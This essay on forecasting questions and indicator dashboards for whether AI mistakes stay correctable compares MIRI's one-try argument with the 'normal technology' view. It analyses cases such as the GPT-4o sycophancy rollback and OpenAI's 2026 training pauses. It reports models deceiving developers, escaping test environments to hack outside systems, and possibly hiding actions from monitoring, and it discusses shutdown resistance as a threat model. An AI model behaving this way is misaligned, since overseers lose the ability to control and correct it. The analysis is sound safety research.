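# Forecasting questions and indicator dashboards for whether AI mistakes can still be corrected

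## What is claimed about second chances, and why it needs measuring

In discussions of AI safety, correctability is how far people can still notice, stop and undo a mistake in an AI system after making it. A second chance is an opportunity to fix a serious mistake of this kind and try again. There have been plenty so far. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's chatbot flatter its users, and the company restored the previous version within days. Researchers disagree sharply about whether people will keep getting second chances as AI systems become more capable. Two kinds of tool can help test their claims. A forecasting question asks people for the probability of a future event and specifies in advance how to determine whether it happened. An indicator dashboard shows several regularly updated measures side by side.

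The disagreement is worth testing because each camp's remedy looks harmful to the other. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, argues that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that such drastic measures would make matters much worse if AI resembles earlier technologies, because they concentrate control over it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spread powerful models widely, so that defenders have them too, but they admit that this could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if one is coming.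 A government cannot compromise between these policies, so it would help to know which view of AI is correct.

### The argument that there may be only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the best-known version of the pessimistic claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He also wrote there that people could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doubts that anyone will get the retries. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

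The reasoning starts from the claim that developers can safely learn only from AI systems too weak to do lasting damage, while the system that matters is the first one strong enough to kill everybody. That system will differ from earlier ones in many ways, and one difference is unavoidable. A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win against its makers, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about how a system that could win would behave. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. According to MIRI, a failure at that point would be final because an AI system pursuing the wrong goal has grounds to resist people's attempts to shut it down or change its goal, either of which would keep it from achieving that goal.

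Yudkowsky's most useful example here is the Viking 1 lander, which worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers had foreseen that something would go wrong far from any technician, so they built the lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to spare an ageing battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut off the channel they needed to fix the mistake, and nobody ever regained contact. This case is a problem for anyone who wants to count shutdown switches and rollback procedures as evidence of correctability, because Viking 1 had a working correction channel until that last update.

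Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from weaker systems and that some errors with a superintelligence might be survivable, but he denies that the learning will be enough. This claim is narrower than critics often take it to be. It does not require sudden progress either. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page of the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the authors' concerns do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow.

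Still, a single try can succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. He adds that developers might catch an AI system attempting to take over, and learn from that. How much this helps depends on how much of the lesson carries over to stronger systems. Several readers made this point in the discussion of *Irretrievability* on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the dispute is about how much carries over and that this can't be determined from historical analogies.

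### The argument that people will go on fixing faults

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a tool under the control of people and organisations, more because of how institutions adopt it than because of the machines themselves. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone hands it consequential decisions, and that a system that misreads its instructions will fail at that earlier stage. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

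They point to past examples. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause a falling market. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, add the early internet worms, programs that copied themselves from computer to computer and did billions of dollars of damage. Society dealt with those through better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. The recovery was not smooth, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default either. They think hospitals, schools and power grids are among the places exposed.

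The two camps disagree directly about deception. An AI system might behave well during evaluation and badly once it has acquired power. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that possibility as central and as the reason safe test results mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and they expect AI to improve both deception and its detection. But they list conditions under which their optimism would fail. One is adoption so rapid that regulators act too late. Another is a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, so that one fault causes data loss everywhere at once.

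Otherwise, the camps are partly talking about different levels of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025 but short of superintelligence, and write that they do not know what comes afterwards. Yudkowsky's claim is about AI that could kill everyone. Both could be right about different periods, in which case the question is when the first period ends and whether anyone will notice. Lawfare's review of the book (2025) lists questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI system. That is the only one that observation can start to answer now.

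### Why the claims cannot be scored as they stand

Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* sum up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Many people make a similar claim about AI faults in general, that we will be able to fix them. No event could show this claim to be wrong, because it doesn't specify who "we" are, how much damage may happen first, or by when the fix must be complete. Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent corrupts the records of forty hospitals, its developer withdraws it after nine days, and technicians restore most of the records from backups. An optimist will say that they fixed it, while a pessimist will ask about the records that were never recovered, or say that the agent was far too weak for the episode to matter.

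The pessimistic claim is hard to test for a different reason. In one of the clearer definitions from that discussion, a LessWrong reader called a try critical if the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. By that definition, a failure that people survive and repair was probably never critical. Even a hundred successful corrections would not refute the claim, and the failure that would confirm it might leave nobody to record it. The claim may still be true, but anyone who wants evidence before such a failure has to ask what each side expects to see earlier.

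A signpost is an observation named in advance because it would shift belief about whether second chances will remain. How far it should shift belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is on one view than on the other. Signposts are useful on Narayanan and Kapoor's own view. They advise policymakers to be ready to change course if the trajectory of AI changes, which is hard to do without first saying what a change would look like. They also name the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key measure to track.

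Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay recast it as a problem in control theory, the engineering of systems that steer themselves. In this account, disaster comes when something drifts off course faster than its controller can bring it back. On Viking 1, the rate of correction fell to zero. The French generals of 1940, another of Yudkowsky's examples, underestimated how fast the Germans would advance and overestimated how fast they could respond. Both camps could accept this description, and it could give them common measures, such as the number of days between the start of a fault and its discovery, or between discovery and repair.

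### Questions, platforms, markets, indices and dashboards

A forecasting question usually comes with resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding which answer is correct, and a resolution source, the document, dataset or person that settles the answer. A simple example is "Will OpenAI announce on its website, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, that it has replaced a deployed model with an earlier version because of a fault?" Good questions take work to write. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier attempts to automate this work relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which limited what the questions could be about. There is no similar daily data on AI faults, so somebody has to decide what to ask and which source to accept.

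A prediction platform is a website that gathers many people's probabilities on such questions. Metaculus, a well-known one, has a question on when AI will reach "human-machine intelligence parity". On a prediction market, people trade contracts. A contract might pay one dollar if a certain developer withdraws a certain model by July. If it sells for 20 cents, the traders together put the chance at roughly 20%. Forecasting tournaments score participants against one another over many questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers ran the team that won a tournament held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, they recruited thousands of online volunteers and each year put the top 2% on teams together. Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*,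 hoped that later tournaments would test the rival views of human nature beneath policy debates, and tournaments could reasonably be used to test rival views about second chances too.

The other two instruments, safety indexes and dashboards, involve no prediction. A safety index rates AI developers on a fixed list of safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes one that gives companies letter grades. The most familiar dashboard is probably the one Johns Hopkins University put online in January 2020 to show Covid-19 cases and deaths by country. A dashboard on whether AI mistakes can still be corrected might show how long developers take to withdraw a faulty model and how many of them rehearse doing so.

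### The clairvoyance test

Tetlock checks the wording of a question with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without first asking what you meant. Decision analysts have long used the same imaginary clairvoyant, and *Decision Flexibility* (2013) describes his limits. He can say how the next coin flip will land, but not whether you should be betting on horses instead. He also can't answer "Will anything strange happen when I next flip this coin?", because that would take a psychic willing to volunteer information.

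Optimists claim that if a widely used AI system behaves dangerously, its developer will fix it. A clairvoyant could not judge this without asking which systems count as widely used, what behaviour is dangerous, and whether a patch that works for a month is a fix. A question he could answer by checking every public statement up to the deadline might be "Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI state publicly, before 1 January 2028, that it ended all customer access to a deployed model because of that model's behaviour?" This question covers much less than the original claim. It leaves out whether the withdrawal came in time, and a "no" could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody acted.

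The claim "The first failure of a sufficiently capable AI will allow no retry" is vaguer. It sets no threshold for "sufficiently capable", and LessWrong readers soon asked what counts as a first try. One could instead ask, "Will fewer than a million people be alive on 1 January 2040?" A clairvoyant could answer that at once, but forecasters who said yes could never collect, so they would have little incentive to state their true probabilities. A precursor is more practical: "Will a developer or government agency report, before 1 January 2029, that an AI system outside a test kept running for more than 24 hours after its operator tried to shut it down?" Yudkowsky could fairly object that a "no" would be weak evidence about superintelligence, since a system capable of overpowering humanity might cause no trouble beforehand.

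A forecasting question can be clear and still fail to measure what matters. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the Metaculus question on parity for this, because it defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. When they wrote, forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. They think the definition is so watered down that we can learn little from the figure about AI's effects on the world. They also distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe more generally, because there is no class of similar past events to work from and the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". Their objection is strong against a single probability of catastrophe, but much weaker against questions about withdrawals and failed shutdowns, which can resolve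 within a year or two and let us check whose expectations were wrong.

### What a question can do that a dashboard cannot

A forecasting question makes people commit to a probability. Someone who says 90% and turns out wrong loses at least some reputation, and the results of many questions show whose judgement to trust. A question can also be about an event that has never happened, for which a dashboard would show only zeros. In early November 1982, a dashboard at Viking 1's mission control would have correctly shown a fading battery and a healthy radio link. Answering the question "Will we lose contact with the lander within a week of the next update?" would have required somebody to think about what the update might overwrite.

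Dashboards are better than forecasting questions at showing slow change. Suppose the typical time between the first report of a serious fault and the withdrawal of the model rose from three days to five, then to nine. A question on whether it would pass thirty days would resolve "no" every year while the situation got steadily worse. A dashboard would show the rise, and nobody would have to guess beforehand which threshold will matter. It also gives an attentive reader some chance of spotting a change no one had thought to ask about, though only in what someone chose to measure. But a dashboard cannot settle an argument. Two people can look at the same rising line, one seeing growing caution in the investigations and the other a loss of control, and neither has to predict what the line will do next. A question about next year's figure, with the dashboard as its resolution source, would make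 them commit to a prediction.

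## Choosing which claims are worth a question

The claim that people will keep fixing AI faults contains at least four smaller claims: someone will notice the fault, someone with the power to act will decide to act, the action will work, and the damage will be repairable. The Viking 1 engineers knew something was wrong and wanted to fix it, but no command could reach the lander. In the hypothetical hospital case, the withdrawal worked, but some records were still lost.

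Splitting the claim shows where the two camps disagree. Both expect a developer to withdraw a chatbot that embarrasses it. They disagree about whether people will notice an AI system that behaves well only during testing, and whether a very capable system would let anyone switch it off. Questions should focus on those two parts, because an answer that both camps expected won't change anybody's mind.

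*AI safety forecasting questions*, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, covers topics from chip factories to warning signs and gives each question one to three stars for importance. It also sorts the three-star questions by what to do with them, such as putting them in a forecasting tournament or starting a research project. One three-star question is how likely the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. This matters a great deal for correctability because nobody can withdraw copies they can't find, but the list marks the question as possibly unresolvable. The stars are also only a judgement of importance, and the answer to an important question may still change nobody's mind. We can calculate whether it would.

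### How far an answer should move you

Suppose you give a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that people will still be able to correct serious AI mistakes in 2035, and you are considering this question: "Of the next five serious faults reported in deployed models, will developers reverse or withdraw at least four within 14 days?" (A real version would have to define "serious".) You think the chance of a "yes" is 0.7 if your hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 for a "yes" and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for a "no".

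You update by multiplying your odds by the ratio. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. After a "yes" they become 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, which is a probability of about 0.72. After a "no" they become 0.75, a probability of about 0.43.

The expected belief change is the average size of these two shifts, weighted by how likely each answer is. The overall chance of a "yes" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the expected change is 0.58 × 0.124 + 0.42 × 0.171, or about 0.14. This ignores the direction of the shifts. If rises counted as positive and falls as negative, the weighted average would be zero, because someone who expects to become more optimistic on balance should already be more optimistic.

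A shortcut for calculating the expected change is 2*p*(1 − *p*) × |*a* − *b*|, where *p* is your prior probability and *a* and *b* are the two chances of a "yes". For a given prior, only the gap between the two chances matters. The formula also shows why people who are nearly certain are hard to move. With a prior of 0.99, the same question has an expected change of only 0.006.

A more vivid question is whether an AI mistake will make the front page of a national newspaper next year. You might put the chance at 0.90 if corrections stay available and 0.88 if they don't. People would talk about this event far more than about withdrawal times, but the expected change is about 0.01, a fifteenth of the figure for the withdrawal question. A third kind of question is about a rare and alarming event, such as an AI system running for a month while its developer tries and fails to stop it.

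| Question | Chance of "yes" if corrections stay available | Chance of "yes" if not | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five faults reversed in 14 days | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| AI mistake on a front page | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Month-long failure to stop a system | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

A "yes" to the last question would be very strong evidence against the hypothesis, but it has less than a 5% chance. The question is useful as an alarm, but for learning something by a set date, it is worth less than a third as much as the question about the five faults.

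### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for informative questions about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It used an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 of the 22 participants were sceptics and 11 were researchers concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions.

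The work took eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each summarised the other's view before the two looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and wrote four more careful versions that took about an hour each. Nearly all the questions would resolve by 2030. For each one, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes", and the staff calculated the probability of catastrophe if it was "no".

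The debate itself had little effect on forecasts. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI from governments and the public. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

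The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". This is close to the subject of correctability. The median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

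Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it to about 19 points. Weighted by the likelihood of each answer, the expected gap shrinks by 1.2 points. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned side becoming less worried after a "no".

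Six other questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The sceptics put the chance of AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 20% and the concerned group put it at 10%, but the median sceptic thought a "yes" would make almost no difference to the risk. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

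One question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it sought power by, for example, hacking or taking over a bank account. Among concerned forecasters, the median forecast of catastrophe was 30% after a "yes" and 18% after a "no". An attempted shutdown would worry them because it would show that an AI had sought power. Someone optimistic that AI mistakes can be corrected could take the same event as good news. Questions about correctability should therefore separate the fault from the fix, for instance by asking whether a shutdown will succeed if developers attempt one.

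### Why the questions explained so little

Part of the answer is arithmetic, because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. People who expect dangerous AI may also have imagined a "yes" as a system defying a government, while sceptics imagined a lab result that barely meets the criteria.

The Forecasting Research Institute adds in its summary of the study that no single question is likely to close a large disagreement, because if one could, people would already disagree less. This is plausible but not always true. In an invented example from the full report, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so learning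 whether it happens would settle nearly all of their disagreement. The study's actual participants either had no such question or didn't find one.

They also disagreed about timing more than is apparent from the headline numbers. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A question that resolves in 2030 will do little to settle that disagreement.

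The 5% is also for a single question. The study did not measure how people would update if several surprising things happened together, and the figures can't be added up because the events are related. There is some reason to hope for larger updates on claims about second chances, though the study did not test such claims. If the claim is that developers will still be able to withdraw a faulty model in 2032, much less can happen between a question's answer in 2030 and the outcome than if the claim is about 2100.

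### Growing questions from interviews

The institute's other method begins with what experts already worry about. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The expert then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best one, made it more specific and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then repeated the exercise from that imagined future, usually for 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event leads to a revised forecast.

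The 10% threshold was there because experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones. Staff then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with explicit criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the most promising went into a longer survey with about 20 minutes per question.

To score a question, McCaslin and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *U* is extinction and *c* is a "yes", the value of information is

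P(*c*) × KL(P(*U* given *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U* given not *c*), P(*U*)).

This measures expected belief change on a different scale, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is not negligible. Dividing it by the value of learning for certain whether *U* happens gives the percentage of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. The question about five faults scores 6.6%, and the one about the front page scores less than 0.1%.

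For comparison, they took ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as those from the platforms, which was statistically significant (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

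The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was whether, by 2050, AI systems will unintentionally cause more than a million deaths and experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The second-highest, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems will lock large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The expert who suggested this question also wanted it to require an inadequate response, which is the more useful part for studying correctability, but the final version counts only the lockouts.

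A single forecaster can change these averages a lot. The runner-up ranks second because of one superforecaster, who thought the lockouts only 0.5% likely but would have raised the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if they happened. Without that rating, its score falls to about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage shrinks to roughly sixfold. Questions designed to be informative were also expected to beat questions chosen for popularity. The more useful lesson is that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is, since popular questions about AI films and chess scored zero.

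A question's score also depends on who scores it. Superforecasters gave the Metaculus question on human-machine intelligence parity, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is not very informative, a score of 0.14%. A small group of concerned experts gave it 4.2%, their third-highest score out of 13. A set of questions about whether AI mistakes can still be corrected therefore needs scores from both groups, or it will include only the questions that one group finds interesting.

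### Whether people can predict their own updates

All these scores depend on people predicting how they would react to something that hasn't happened, and people may be bad at that. McCaslin and colleagues admit that they don't know whether conditional forecasts are accurate. Many of their forecasters at first gave incoherent ones, implying that an event and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. For the 2030 questions, the one-minute scores and the later, more careful ones were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Everyone gave a question about revenue from deep learning a score of zero in the quick round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the long survey. Scores for the later dates were much steadier between the two rounds overall, though not for most of the low-scoring questions.

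People can also find reasons why an event doesn't count. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration listed several in advance for the METR question, such as that the abilities might be there "only barely", or that a "yes" might prompt people to build better safeguards. Those are reasonable points, but someone with enough of them would never have to change their mind.

The researchers suggest checking this by asking the same people for new forecasts of extinction once the 2030 questions resolve, then comparing those forecasts with the trees' predictions. They also suggest trying the method in fields where the important questions resolve sooner. Some questions about withdrawals and rollbacks could resolve within a year, which would make it possible to see whose predicted updates to trust.

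It also helps to ask people for the chance of a "yes" if the claim is true and the chance if it is false, instead of asking how they would feel about the claim afterwards. Those chances are judgements about the world, and the update follows by arithmetic. They can still be wrong, and a forecaster may pick them to protect a conclusion, but they are recorded before the answer arrives. Someone who wrote down 0.7 and 0.4, gets a "no" and still gives the claim a probability of 0.6 has to say which of the numbers was a mistake.

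## Deciding what counts as a correction

Anyone forecasting whether developers will reverse or withdraw faulty models first needs to define a correction. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies restored an old version of a model, limited individual features, switched a model off for everyone, cancelled a release and paused training. Any of these could count as a correction. The easiest way to write a definition is to go through the cases, because each one raises a choice that is easy to miss without an example.

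A correction has four steps: detecting the fault, deciding to act, reversing or restricting the system, and checking that the fix worked. A record of the case should give each step its own date. The definition also has to settle how to treat differences in:

- whether the model was deployed, meaning available to people outside the company
- who forced the action
- what share of users it affected
- whether the reversal was full or partial
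- how long it lasted
- whether the fault stopped
- whether anyone undid the harm.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timing. The company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored it for two days, and by Sunday they could see something was wrong.

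Late that night OpenAI fixed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version first, overnight, and paying users were due to follow later on the 29th. So OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault, a few hours to reduce it, and about five days in all to remove it.

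The date of detection is less certain than it looks. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. If the testers' unease counts as detection, the company caught the fault before launch and the failure was in the second step. However, the testers who objected were more worried about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery.

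A workable rule is to date detection from the first record, by anyone, of the fault that the developer later acted on. By that rule, detection came on Sunday 27 April at the latest. User complaints should count, because otherwise a developer could make its response look faster by taking longer to admit the problem.

Outsiders usually can't see when the decision to act was made, so they have to use the date of the first action instead. Here the first action was the change to the prompt on Sunday night. If only full rollbacks counted, the date would be a day later.

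For the fourth step, OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, told people that they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior". Neither the notice nor the longer account gives measurements of flattery from before and after the rollback, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it at the time. The missing measurements matter less for a rollback than for other fixes, such as a new patch, because people had already used the old version and knew roughly how it behaved. That is a good reason to record full rollbacks separately from other corrections, even if both count.

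The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Restoring the older version on Tuesday would not have helped anyone who had quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI did not say how many people had acted on bad advice, and it's hard to see how it could have known.

### A restriction that left a gap

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X and as a standalone app. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, xAI restricted its image features. Reporters then found that the standalone app would still make such pictures.

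Three of the four steps took place here, and the reporters carried out the fourth for the company. The fault continued, but it is better to count attempts, including this one, and record separately how each one turned out. If only successful fixes counted as corrections, every correction would succeed by definition, and nobody could calculate how often they fail. A list of the successful software updates to Viking 1, for example, would leave out the one that ended the mission.

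Developers adjust their filters constantly, so a tracker that counts attempts needs a threshold to avoid filling up with thousands of tiny restrictions. A restriction could count if it applies to everyone who uses the model through at least one product, or in at least one country, since companies usually announce which products or countries a restriction covers. The limits on X would meet this threshold. Nobody could check a threshold based on a share of users, such as a tenth, because companies rarely publish how many people use each model.

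The result of a correction should be judged more broadly than the attempt, across all of the developer's products. A fault that remains in any of them hasn't stopped, even if it is gone from the product where people first noticed it. By that standard, the January limits were an attempt at correction with an incomplete result.

### A shut-off that the developer disputed

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company shut off both models for all customers the same day. It restored access to Fable 5 from 1 July, about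 19 days later, with a new classifier, an automatic filter meant to catch dangerous uses.

This was a more impressive correction than the GPT-4o rollback in speed and reach. Switching a model off seems quicker than restoring an old one, which is useful to know for emergencies. But it is unclear whether a fault justified the shutdown.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed it was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known software flaws. It wrote that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Before the launch, it had also spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, though Anthropic conceded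 that someone probably would eventually. It argued that recalling models over a finding this narrow would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't tell from this who was right. If the government was right, it caught a fault within three days of release, but if Anthropic was right, the shut-off was the mistake and was corrected on 1 July.

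The least bad option is probably to require that someone publicly describes a specific fault, and to mark the case as disputed if the developer or the authority denies it. If the developer had to agree that there was a fault, any developer could keep an embarrassing case off the record by denying it. Accepting whatever a government alleges is not much better, since a government might shut down a model for political reasons and get credit for safety. Fable 5 meets the requirement for a public description only because Anthropic published its own understanding of the complaint.

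Recording who forced the action is also useful. Someone asking whether society can stop a model would count government orders, but someone asking whether companies will act against their own interests would not. The Fable 5 case provides evidence on the first question but almost none on the second.

The share of users affected can mislead too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Anthropic presumably cut off Americans because it had no quick way to tell them apart from other users. With such controls in place, the same order about the same alleged fault would have cut off only some users.

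### Faults caught before release

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had said its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

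There is a reasonable case for counting a bad model caught before release as a correction. Suppose one company releases four bad models and withdraws all of them, while another catches four before release. If only deployed models count, the first company has four corrections and the second has none, even though the second was more careful.

A tracker should still leave cancellations out, because they come before there is anything to undo. Companies also drop or rework unreleased models without announcing it, so the public cases are an unknown fraction of the total. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so its cancellation looks more like a revision than a complete abandonment of the model.

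On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which people were already using, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to their projects. A tally of corrections that included cancelled releases would still have gone up by one that day.

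OpenAI's two training pauses are a harder case of the same problem. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 18 August 2026) reports that the company paused "some aspects" of training in response. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as describing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July and describes it as a halt to the development of OpenAI's models. Someone coding the case from Condon's article alone would record a full stop, although OpenAI described a partial one.

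The second pause became public on 25 September. Condon reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites over the summer. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Both may have contributed. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at least six days.

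Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. This check was more thorough than the one OpenAI described for the GPT-4o rollback, but the company was still checking its own work. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that the two groups had not verified this. A record of a correction should therefore include who checked it.

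Whether the first pause worked depends on how you describe the fault. OpenAI used those two weeks to harden its research environments, but a research model still got onto the internet in September. OpenAI may well have fixed the particular weakness that the models exploited in July, but if the fault was that models under test could reach outside systems, it came back within weeks. The description has to be written down when the developer acts, because afterwards people will be tempted to choose whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

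These incidents also show that a model can harm outsiders, such as Hugging Face, without being a product. A definition that excludes training pauses would leave out some of the most serious faults of 2026, so these pauses need their own list.

### Models that nobody can recall

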